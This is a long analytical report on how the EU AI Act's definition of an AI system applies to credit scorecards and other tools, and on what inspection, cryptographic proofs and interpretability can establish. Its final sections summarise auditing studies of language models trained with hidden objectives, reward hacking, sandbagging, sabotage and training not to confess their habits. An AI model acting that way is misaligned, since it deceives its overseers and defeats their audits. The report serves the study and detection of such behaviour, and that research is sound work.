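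This seems to invite definitional gaming. A lender could run the tree, note its boundaries, and have an analyst enter round numbers close to them. Poretschkin and Naeven do not specify how different the new boundaries must be. Requiring a minimum difference wouldn't solve the problem, since people working honestly by hand can end up with the same bins as the tree. An authority would have to find out whether the analyst had seen the tree's output first, and a lender could hide this by not keeping the output.

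The lender would also lose little accuracy. In this experiment, the hand-binned scorecard's AUROC was only 0.0015 lower. That is a single comparison, on a dataset with fewer records and variables than lenders typically use, and the loss in average precision might matter more to a bank. Manual binning is common in the industry, so using it is not in itself a sign of evasion.

Treating hand-made bins as Level 0 has a further problem. The researchers moved the bin boundaries to increase information value, a statistic that measures how well a variable separates defaulters from non-defaulters. The tree algorithm used a different formula for much the same purpose. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules defined "solely" by natural persons, and it is debatable whether someone who derives a rule from a table of defaults has defined it alone. The best defence of the distinction is that the researchers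 rejected bins they could not explain, which takes a kind of judgement that the algorithm lacks. But a hurried analyst might skip that step, and the scorecard would look the same.

### SPIDeRR, a questionnaire for rheumatic diseases

The SPIDeRR system estimates how likely people with muscle or joint complaints are to have certain rheumatic diseases. Users answer an online questionnaire about their symptoms, earlier diagnoses and basic personal details, and a logistic regression turns the answers into a probability. Researchers chose the variables for their clinical relevance and fitted the weights to earlier answers. The system is not yet deployed, and its weights will stay fixed once it is. On the scale above, it would be at Level 1.

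Villalobos-Quesada, whose article is part of the SPIDeRR project, turned the seven elements of the definition into a list of questions called the NAIS framework. Each question asks for a yes or no and then for an explanation. For autonomy and inference, the framework asks about development and use separately, and for SPIDeRR the answers differ:

| Question | During development | In use |
|---|---|---|
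| Does the system start or carry out any process without human intervention? | Yes: once researchers start the training, it estimates the weights | No: a user enters the answers and requests a result |
| Does it derive models or outputs by learning, reasoning or modelling? | Yes: it derives the weights from data | No, or barely: it applies a fixed formula that a person could work out by hand |

The remaining questions were easy to answer. SPIDeRR runs on machines, has objectives and produces outputs that can influence its surroundings, but it does not adapt after deployment.

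The table's answer on autonomy is open to dispute. SPIDeRR calculates a result without help once the user requests it, which is enough for some autonomy under the Commission's guidelines. Villalobos-Quesada gives more weight to the need for a person to start the process. Two careful assessors could therefore agree on everything SPIDeRR does and still answer differently.

Villalobos-Quesada does not conclude whether SPIDeRR is an AI system. SPIDeRR might have the "narrow" kind of inference that the Commission excludes, but it doesn't seem to match any of the Commission's examples. It is also unclear how to weigh a system's development against its use. The Act regulates products on the market, which is a reason to focus on what a system does in use, but the Commission does not require every element of the definition to be present during use. Nobody has explained what follows if a system infers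 but lacks autonomy.

The case for including SPIDeRR seems somewhat better, because it did infer during development, the phase that matters most on the Commission's reading. The project's researchers know where every variable and weight came from, but a regulator with full access to their records would still face the same legal question.

This uncertainty can also lead people to read the definition too cautiously. Villalobos-Quesada has seen this in practice, and cites a Dutch non-profit that advised organisations to "err on the side of caution". Research groups may then do compliance work for simple statistical tools that the Act was never meant to cover. National authorities could also disagree about whether the same tool is an AI system.

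### Practitioners classifying their own systems

Companies will make most of these classifications themselves, often through employees without legal training. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied how 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff classified AI systems. The researchers built a web tool that asks a fixed series of questions and then assigns the system to one of the Act's risk levels or places it outside the Act.

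Eleven employees each used the tool on an AI project of their own while at least two evaluators watched. The employees often had difficulty deciding whether their system met the definition of an AI system. Ten answered a follow-up questionnaire, and half of them said they felt confident using the tool on their own.

The other 67 employees used the tool without anyone watching, while it recorded which help pages they opened. Twenty-one of these employees said that particular questions were difficult. Nine named the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment, so the definition may not have been their biggest obstacle. Definitions and worked examples were the most popular forms of help. Only about 9% of users opened an expert's contact details, although the group rated access to an expert very highly in the questionnaire.

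Schnitzer and colleagues saw several people misclassify their systems, but they report no error rate. They also did not have different people classify the same system, so they could not measure agreement. They mention an earlier study by Hanif and colleagues that focused on accuracy, but it used a draft of the Act. Schnitzer and colleagues collected their data before the Commission issued its guidelines on the definition. The employees they observed brought projects they already regarded as AI, so the results provide little evidence about borderline cases such as scorecards.

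The wording of the tool's question about the definition could easily mislead a user. It asks, among other things, whether the system "infers responses rather than following only fixed rules". A finished scorecard follows only fixed rules, but in a sense so does a neural network whose weights no longer change. Someone who looked only at the finished product might answer no for both. To answer as the Commission intends, the user has to know how the system was built, and employees who bought it from a supplier may not know that.

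### What lenders and the European Central Bank say

Lenders have argued for years that logistic regression is not AI. *Understanding Credit Scoring* (2024), a paper from the European Banking Federation and six other associations of lenders and credit-data companies, describes logistic regression and decision trees as "rule-based", with parameters set by human programmers. The associations wanted a recital saying that the Act should address such techniques only when combined with machine learning, but the final Act does not include one.

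"Rule-based" fairly describes how a finished scorecard works, but it leaves out where the rules came from. The associations' position would also exclude decision trees, which Poretschkin and Naeven classify as clearly having the capability to infer.

The argument then moved to the Commission's guidelines. *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Commission departments had delayed them because they disagreed about logistic regression in credit scoring. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, says that it and other financial groups helped move the Commission towards a narrower interpretation. According to MLex's *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act*, banks wanted the exclusion so that they could escape the Act.

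Even after the guidelines were published, there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act, according to *AI's impact on banking*, a November 2025 newsletter article by banking supervisors (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025).

The industry's best argument is that people can understand these models. The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) illustrates this with a formula for predicting motor insurance claims. The weight for the driver's age is −0.025, so each additional year lowers the expected number of claims by about 2.5%. The effect of age would be harder to read from a neural network.

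Article 3(1) does not mention explainability, though it is a good reason to regulate a model lightly. The actuaries therefore also apply the definition's elements and conclude that their models lack autonomy, adaptiveness and the capability to infer. Adaptiveness is optional, so its absence proves little. For the other two, they say experts fully specify the equation, including its parameters. Yet they also say that updating a model involves "a new statistical estimation" from selected data, which means that the parameter values come from the data, even though experts choose and approve the equation.

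Lenders often add that their scorecards do not learn while in use. That wouldn't distinguish regression from more complex methods, at least at the 13 banks in Singh and colleagues' workshops. Some of those banks used decision trees and neural networks, but none allowed a model to keep learning after deployment. If fixed weights were enough to keep a system out of the definition, those neural networks would be excluded too.

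The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has asked for something narrower. *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) recommends expressly excluding linear and logistic regression from the high-risk category when lenders use them for credit scoring, again because people can fully explain such models. The exclusion would leave the definition of an AI system alone, and it would be easier to verify, because an examiner with white-box access can see whether a finished model is a regression. But the ECB makes an exception for regressions that form part of more complex AI systems. To apply the exception to the tree-binned scorecard, the examiner would have to decide whether the tree is part of the system, and would need the development records again.

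Both the ECB and the industry argue that banking rules already control these models. But the ECB also points out that banking supervisors have different priorities from the authorities that enforce the AI Act, and generally will not or cannot pursue breaches of it. A scorecard could protect a bank well from losses and still treat some applicants unfairly.

The German Association of Actuaries argues more convincingly that if a simple regression and a neural network carry the same duties, companies have less reason to choose the model that people can understand. But the scorecard experiment suggests that exempting only Level 1 models would give lenders a reason to relabel bins made by a decision tree as an analyst's work.

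By April 2026 German banks and insurers feared that the Commission's AI Office might extend the definition to common statistical methods. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) proposes its own test. Regression by itself would not be AI, but a system that uses it could be if other components materially shape its "decision-shaping logic", for instance through data-driven changes to how it transforms or combines variables. Binning transforms variables, so the tree-binned scorecard could count as AI even under the industry's test. The committee exempts preparatory steps that do not materially influence the decision, so a lender could reply that binning is only preparation and that anyone can trace its effect.

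The European Commission has not resolved this. The general principles in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) refer readers to the earlier guidelines on what counts as an AI system. Those guidelines warn against applying the definition "mechanically" and call for an assessment of each system's characteristics, which is hard to reconcile with exempting every logistic regression.

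In its *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) argues that the draft makes the boundary even less clear. One of its examples is a grade calculator that computes a weighted average. The draft appears to consider whether this tool is exempt from the high-risk rules, although a program that infers nothing should not need an exemption.

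Lenders will have to choose their designs before these questions are settled. Credit scoring becomes a high-risk use in December 2027, and retraining a model takes months, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026). Consultants have been advising banks on the definition since at least March 2025, when Advisense's *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025) described logistic regression with manually selected variables and fixed weights as probably outside it, and contrasted this with models that select variables automatically. AFME also wants to exempt regression with manually selected variables, but it does not specify who must set the bins. A lender might therefore try to apply the exemption to a scorecard with bins set by a decision tree, which Poretschkin and Naeven would place at Level 3a.

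## What inspection can establish in principle

An outside examiner has to use queries, code, weights or records to work out how a system came about. Better tools will make some of that easier, but several limits on what inspection can establish are mathematical and would remain even with perfect tools.

### Two programs with the same answers

Suppose two lenders decide on loans from two facts: whether the applicant has missed a payment (x₁) and whether the applicant already has another loan (x₂). Each fact is 1 for yes and 0 for no. At one lender, an employee wrote the rule by hand: refuse anyone with both. The other lender fitted a formula to past loans and refuses anyone whose total is above zero:

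total = 1.9x₁ + 2.2x₂ − 3.1

| Missed a payment | Has another loan | Hand-written rule | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Approve | −3.1: approve |
| 1 | 0 | Approve | −1.2: approve |
| 0 | 1 | Approve | −0.9: approve |
| 1 | 1 | Refuse | 1.0: refuse |

An examiner who submits all four kinds of applicant gets the same decisions from both lenders, and more queries would reveal nothing new. The same argument applies to tables of any size. If two programs give the same output for every input, any procedure that uses only their outputs must reach the same verdict on both. If the law counts the learned formula as AI and the hand-written rule as ordinary software, that verdict will be wrong about one of them.

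White-box access helps here because the examiner can see that one lender uses a rule and the other a weighted formula. But the second lender could replace the formula with a table of its four answers. If the first lender also stores its rule as a table, the two files could be identical, even though one came from data and the other from an employee's judgement. The examiner could then tell them apart only by using development records or testimony.

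It is easier to tell whether a system was trained or written by hand when the system is large. Nobody could hand-write a program that answers questions on thousands of subjects in fluent prose, so a chatbot's answers to a few queries are good evidence that it contains a trained model. The distinction is hardest to establish for short formulas such as scorecards, which a person could plausibly have written.

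Adaptiveness is easier to detect from a system's behaviour. An examiner can submit the same applicants in January and in June and see whether the answers have changed. But a change would not show whether the program had learned from new data or an employee had edited the numbers. An effect-based test avoids this difficulty, because two programs that give the same answers have the same effect on each applicant.

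### Rice's theorem

A computer science theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 seems to set a much broader limit. It concerns properties that depend only on the function a program computes, such as "refuses at least one applicant", so two programs that always give the same answers either both have the property or both lack it. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has the property.

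The proof shows that such an algorithm could be used to determine whether any program finishes on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Suppose a program that never finishes on any input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let Q be a program that has the property. To find out whether a program M finishes on an input w, we could write a new program that first runs M on w, discards the result, and then runs Q on its own input. If M finishes on w, the new program computes the same function as Q and so has the property. If M never finishes on w, the new program never finishes either and so lacks the property. Applying the supposed algorithm to the new program would therefore show whether M finishes on w.

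The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but an examiner may still be able to settle the question for a particular program. A trained network is an especially easy case in theory. If its weights are fixed and its inputs have a maximum length, it has finitely many possible inputs and processes each one in a known number of steps, so an examiner could run them all and check any property of its behaviour.

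Checking every possible input may be completely impractical. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) tested a language model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows 151,936⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10²¹²²⁴, possible prompts of 4,096 tokens. By contrast, a scorecard with six variables and five bins for each can distinguish only 15,625 kinds of applicant, and a laptop could score them all almost instantly. An AI agent with outside storage and no limit on its steps is closer to the programs that Rice's theorem covers, though a real deployment limits both storage and steps.

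Rice's theorem is largely irrelevant to the capability to infer, which on the Commission's reading depends mainly on how someone built the system. The two loan programs compute the same function even though they were built differently. Whether someone fitted a program to data is therefore not a property of the function it computes, and the theorem does not affect whether an examiner can check it.

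### Many explanations for one network

Some legal questions concern what happens inside a finished system. The German Banking Industry Committee, for example, proposed a test of whether a component materially shapes a system's "decision-shaping logic". An examiner might try to apply this test to a neural network using *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer the steps by which a network reaches its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three stages: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

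Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether this procedure leads to a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking for "A or B" and then ruling out "A and B", or by checking separately for "A without B" and "B without A" and combining the results.

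The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They counted a circuit as perfect if it still gave every correct answer after they removed the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the neuron's activity. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 valid readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

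The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's steps would. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and the search found 159 ways of matching them to the neurons. By the field's criteria, then, the network implemented two different algorithms, each in several places.

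Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from the circuit search from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but not to one. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

These results come from toy networks, and large language models might behave differently. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why.

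However, a regulator may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference that will rarely matter to a court. A legal claim is safe if it holds under every valid explanation, even if the explanations differ in other ways. For the XOR network, every valid explanation must make the output depend on both inputs. A regulator could therefore apply a rule about which facts a system uses, but might not be able to apply one about whether the network computes "A and B" as an intermediate step.

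This reply has a weakness, because the explanations may have in common only what simple queries would have revealed anyway, such as whether changing an input changes the output. If they share something more, someone has to establish that all of them share it, and nobody can list every circuit in a large network. Making a claim coarser does not guarantee agreement either. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found that, in one small language model, 39.5% of pairs of defensible analyses disagreed even on a claim with two possible values.

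### Explanations from the company under scrutiny

Having many valid explanations is a bigger problem when the company under investigation gets to choose one. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial settings. Engineers debugging their own model all want the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused someone a loan has no incentive to offer one that would help the applicant challenge the decision.

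They criticize *post-hoc explanations*, which software produces for individual decisions after the model has made them. One common kind estimates how much each fact about an applicant contributed to the decision. Another describes a change that would have reversed it, such as a higher income. A complicated model has no uniquely correct explanation of either kind, so the result depends on the bank's choice of explanation method, its settings, the comparison data, and the model itself.

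These choices give the bank a lot of discretion over how it explains a decision. On a public dataset of German borrowers, Bordt and colleagues found, for each person, more than 100 different changes that would have reversed the decision. On medical data, a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94% of predictions, but the explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. A company could therefore choose a favourable explanation without saying anything false.

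One of their experiments bears on whether an explanation can show that a system learned something. They trained one classifier on breast cancer data until it reached 96% accuracy, and another of the same kind on random labels, from which it could learn nothing useful about cancer. The explanations of the two classifiers were hard to tell apart.

Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can query a system to ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly. This is good advice when testing for discrimination and other effects, but not for a mechanism-based test, because queries cannot distinguish the two loan programs. The examiner must then rely on the code and development records, which come from the same company. An authority can at least reduce the company's discretion by choosing the method and settings itself before anyone sees the results.

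The argument is weaker for simple models. Bordt and colleagues expected models that people can read directly to be harder to misrepresent, but they knew of no research testing this in an adversarial setting.

### Fixing a record in advance

Cryptography can stop a company from secretly changing its records after an investigation begins. The company publishes a short fingerprint of a file, called a *commitment*, and keeps the file private. If it later hands over the file, an examiner recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the published one. With a good fingerprinting method, finding a different file with the same fingerprint is infeasible.

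For a training log, the company could publish a fingerprint every day, calculated from that day's entries and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry would then change every later fingerprint. The company can also arrange the data so it can reveal selected entries and prove they belong to the committed log, while keeping the rest secret.

A match shows that the company has not altered the log since it published the fingerprint, but not that the log was accurate or complete to begin with. A lender could leave its use of a decision tree out of the log, record only an analyst typing in the bins, and publish a fingerprint that matches.

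### Proving that a declared model produced an output

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. To prove that a particular model gave a particular answer, the company proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It fixes the model's architecture and weights, and publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model on the user's input and keeps all the intermediate values.
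3. Its software rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers. Operations that are awkward to write as equations become lookups in a fixed table.
4. The software generates a proof that the company knows weights matching the commitment, and intermediate values that satisfy all the equations.
5. The user or an auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output.

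The checker does not have to repeat the whole computation. Many of these systems use a method called sumcheck. Suppose the company claims that a polynomial g(a, b) adds up to v over the four cases in which a and b are each 0 or 1. It sends the checker a polynomial with one variable:

s₁(t) = g(t, 0) + g(t, 1)

The checker confirms that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = v and replies with a random number r₁. The company then sends s₂(t) = g(r₁, t). The checker confirms that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = s₁(r₁), picks another random number r₂, and confirms that s₂(r₂) = g(r₁, r₂).

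If v is wrong, the company has to send a false polynomial in at least one round. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so they will almost certainly differ at a number chosen at random from a very large range. Each round halves the number of terms, so 30 rounds can cover more than a billion.

The resulting guarantee is strong but narrow. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that uses a separate proof for each layer of a network. The checker learns only that some weights consistent with the commitment turn the input into the output. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) makes the same point more generally, stating that a valid proof certifies only the relation that someone encoded in the equations.

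### What the proofs cost

These proofs have become much faster to produce. *DiFR*, a 2025 paper, cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Solberg's system, Sable, takes about 0.02 seconds per token for a model more than four times as large, although its proofs do not hide the weights.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. Its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The table combines figures from Solberg, Xia and colleagues, and Liang, Guo and colleagues (*zkLLMPoT*, 2026). The tests used different hardware, so the comparison is only rough.

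| System | What a proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Time to generate proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | A whole generated sequence | 124 million and 270 million | 174 and 86 tokens per minute |
| Sable | A whole reply, including random choices between words | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | By default, the next token after a passage of text | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in batches |
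| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A model's score on text that an auditor chooses | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations |

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that generating a proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model with Sable, and 70 to 95 times as long with FlashProve. An auditor could afford this for selected decisions. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents at public computing prices.

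The method also reduces accuracy. Ordinary neural networks use rounded arithmetic, whose results can vary with the hardware and how the provider groups requests. Solberg therefore had to define an exact whole-number version of each model. For one 32-billion-parameter model, this version and the original ranked the same next token first in 86.3% of cases. A proof about the whole-number version is evidence about a product only if the company serves that version.

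Checking a random sample of layers takes less work but gives weaker assurance. If a company tampers with one layer in every run, an auditor who checks a quarter of the layers in each of ten independent runs would, by Wang's formula, have a probability of at least 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, of catching it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a single run of a sampling scheme on a model with 70 billion parameters.

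### Proofs about training

Proofs about training are more relevant to the capability to infer than proofs about outputs, but they take much more computation for large models. Proving a fine-tuning step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as running it, and training a large model from scratch requires many steps.

Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving a model's performance instead of its training. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model scores on it. The auditor chooses the text after the commitment because a developer who knew it in advance could tune the model to it. The proof does not establish how the weights were produced, or even that they came from training.

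A full proof of training may already be practical for the systems at the centre of the legal dispute. Liang and colleagues re-ran an earlier system that proves a logistic regression was trained on a committed dataset with a declared learning algorithm. Making the commitment took about an hour and generating the proof took ten minutes for a model with about 1,000 parameters, far more than a typical scorecard has.

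Such a proof can establish that a declared training run produced the weights, but a lender outside the Act would want to show that no training took place. The proof cannot establish this, because it covers only one computation and the lender may have run others beforehand. So the lender could not use it to show that its analyst never looked at a decision tree.

### Why a proof cannot apply the legal word

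Cryptographers call a proof that a model produced an output "verifiable inference". They use "inference" in the engineer's sense, so one could also prove that the hand-written loan rule produced an output, even though the rule falls outside the Act.

To prove that a system infers in the Act's sense, someone would first have to express "infers" in equations. They could do this for "this algorithm fitted these weights to this dataset", and a proof could then establish that fact beyond reasonable doubt. But the proof would be compatible with both positions that Poretschkin sets out on logistic regression, so it could not settle whether the fitting counts as inference.

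Autonomy is even harder to capture, because a proof could show that the recruitment program gave an applicant 14 points but not what a recruiter then did with the score.

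## Experiments on interpretability as audit evidence

The AI Act requires a high-risk system's technical documentation to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". A rejected job applicant may want to know whether a hiring program took their sex into account. Interpretability might answer such questions about how a system works, but before relying on an answer, an authority would need to know whether it is correct and whether a second examiner would reach it too. Both checks are needed because two examiners who use the same faulty method can agree on a wrong answer.

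### Whether a second analyst would agree

Mahale tested agreement on GPT-2 small, an early, very small language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Anna". Circuit-finding software estimates how much each of the model's 32,491 internal connections contributes to the answer and keeps the most important ones. The analyst must first choose how to alter the sentence for comparison, how to disable a connection, how to measure the effect, and how many connections to keep. Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the analysis plan before the main run.

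Each combination of options represents the choices one analyst could defend. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the cut-off. A fixed program then turned each of these circuits into a short statement that a provider might put in its documentation. Each statement named the part of the network mainly responsible for the behaviour (early, middle or late layers) and specified whether the computation was concentrated in a few components or spread over many.

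Mahale's main measure, the *flip rate*, is the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of analyses, n is the number that lead to a particular statement, and the sum runs over the statements. Suppose ten analysts study one model, and six attribute a behaviour to early layers and four to late layers. The flip rate is 1 − (6×5 + 4×3)/(10×9), or about 53%, which means that 24 of the 45 pairs of analysts disagree.

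Mahale also proposes a rule for when a provider may file such a statement. The provider declares the range of defensible analyses, runs them, and files the most common statement only if at least a share 1 − α of the analyses support it, where α is the tolerance for disagreement. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analyses would have to agree, so the ten analysts' statement about early layers would fail because only 60% supported it.

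In the experiment, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, that the behaviour was due to many components, mainly in early layers, came from only 41.1% of the analyses. The second most common, that it was due to a few components in late layers, came from 28.5%. The choice of how to measure the damage had the most influence, but prescribing a single method would still leave a flip rate of 59.4%.

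Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were responsible. Random selections of the same number of connections disagreed more often, so the circuits carried some information.

Because a regulator may not care which layers produce a decision, Mahale also tested statements written for a person affected by it. These statements begin with the part of the input that mattered most. The simplest version allowed only two answers, and the more common one had a share of 72.9%, still below what the proposed rule requires for filing.

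The flip rate does not measure how often two real auditors would disagree. Mahale's grid weights every combination equally, whereas auditors might mostly choose similar settings. One way of measuring damage also accounted for 52% of the surviving analyses, because the cut-off eliminated most of the others.

### Different circuits, same computation?

The analysts' disagreement would matter less if their circuits used different connections but did the same computation. Mahale tested this by comparing which sentences each circuit completed correctly. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of the sentences.

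Mahale's circuits agreed about as often as they would by chance. Two students who guess every answer on a true-or-false test will agree on about half the questions. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. For Mahale's circuits it was 0.015, so they were not interchangeable.

A weakness of the check is that about a third of the statements came from the smallest circuits, which had only ten connections and completed about half of the sentences correctly. An authority could reasonably refuse to accept such a poor account of a model's behaviour. Requiring large circuits would not help much. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but random selections of that size agreed just as perfectly, so the agreement is not evidence about the mechanism.

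The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has published a plan to repeat it on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run the experiment as of August 2026. Results on larger models might be more or less stable.

Experts have disagreed in this way at least once. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare directly.

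An authority could force analysts to agree by prescribing every setting in advance. It would then need another way to check whether the prescribed method gives correct answers.

### Audits of models with a planted secret

Researchers can test for correctness by planting a secret in a model and asking people who don't know the secret to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate the model. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

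People cannot repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Anthropic's researchers later gave the same task to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, while many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings found it in 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data were both key to success. The researchers had used this task while developing the agents, which may have inflated the results.

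Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted habits, and trained every version not to admit its habit. Some versions subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and others give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the habit. An investigation succeeded if any of the guesses was right.

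| What the agent could use | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Conversation and simple prompting tools | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversation and tools in which another AI model writes many varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6–58.0% |
| Conversation and a tool that alters internal activity to make answers more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The other white-box tools, some of which identified concepts active inside the model while others translated internal activity into words, gave mixed results. On the easiest group of models to audit, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. On models with stronger training against confession, white-box tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on average.

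Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agents often had useful evidence but failed to act on it. One white-box tool pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheats on coding tests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The honesty tool caused models to report faults they didn't have, which misled the agents. A more capable agent, or a human expert, might make better use of the same tools.

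These results do not show that an authority can do without white-box access. The planted secrets were habits, which by definition show up in behaviour, so such a test favours black-box methods. Some of the black-box tools also need more than a chat window, because they make the model continue a text without the usual chat format or force its reply to begin with chosen words. An authority would have to ask the company for that access.

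The right answers in these experiments are also less certain than they seem. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B, and only 7 clearly showed their documented habit. To pass, a model had to show the habit in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than the original Qwen model. The success rates in the table come from the larger Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues tested those separately and found that they showed their habits more strongly than the original Llama model.

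### False alarms

Authorities will investigate many systems that have no hidden behavior, so they also need to know how often a method wrongly reports one. AuditBench cannot measure this because all its models have a planted behavior, and an agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty as long as the tenth is right.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, examined *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and deliberately included three that did not. Another team had to tell them apart.

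In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' answers and internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three of the others. In the second phase, they could also train the models further, and they classified two correctly. Taylor and colleagues do not estimate error rates from so few models and a single team of investigators.

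The investigators' internal evidence came from *probes*, small classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's internal activity. A probe for deception correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models. But probes also raised false alarms, because the opposing team had given some models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The investigators struggled to decide which results to trust.

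In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign models. An Anthropic auditor using an automated auditing agent correctly classified all five models within two hours. The agent alone caught only one saboteur, because the incriminating examples got lost among thousands of transcripts when it compiled its overall report. The saboteurs were easier to catch because they had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and the auditor relied on the models' behaviour rather than their internal activity.

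Probes may still become a good source of evidence on narrower questions. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes on large open-weight models detected statements that the models represented as false and outperformed black-box monitors that cost far more to run.

An auditor who discovers a planted habit can usually confirm it by getting the model to display it again. The auditor uses the white-box evidence to decide what to test, and the model's behaviour is the proof. A claim about mechanism is harder to confirm because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as with the two loan programs that gave the same answers.

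### Plain-language explanations of large models

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a large language model to produce readable explanations of the original model's internal activity. The first copy turns a snapshot of that activity into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt snapshot is close to the original.

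Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

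This is a good model for how an authority might use interpretability. The internal evidence indicated where to look, and development records confirmed the explanation. An examiner with only the descriptions would have had a plausible but unproven explanation.

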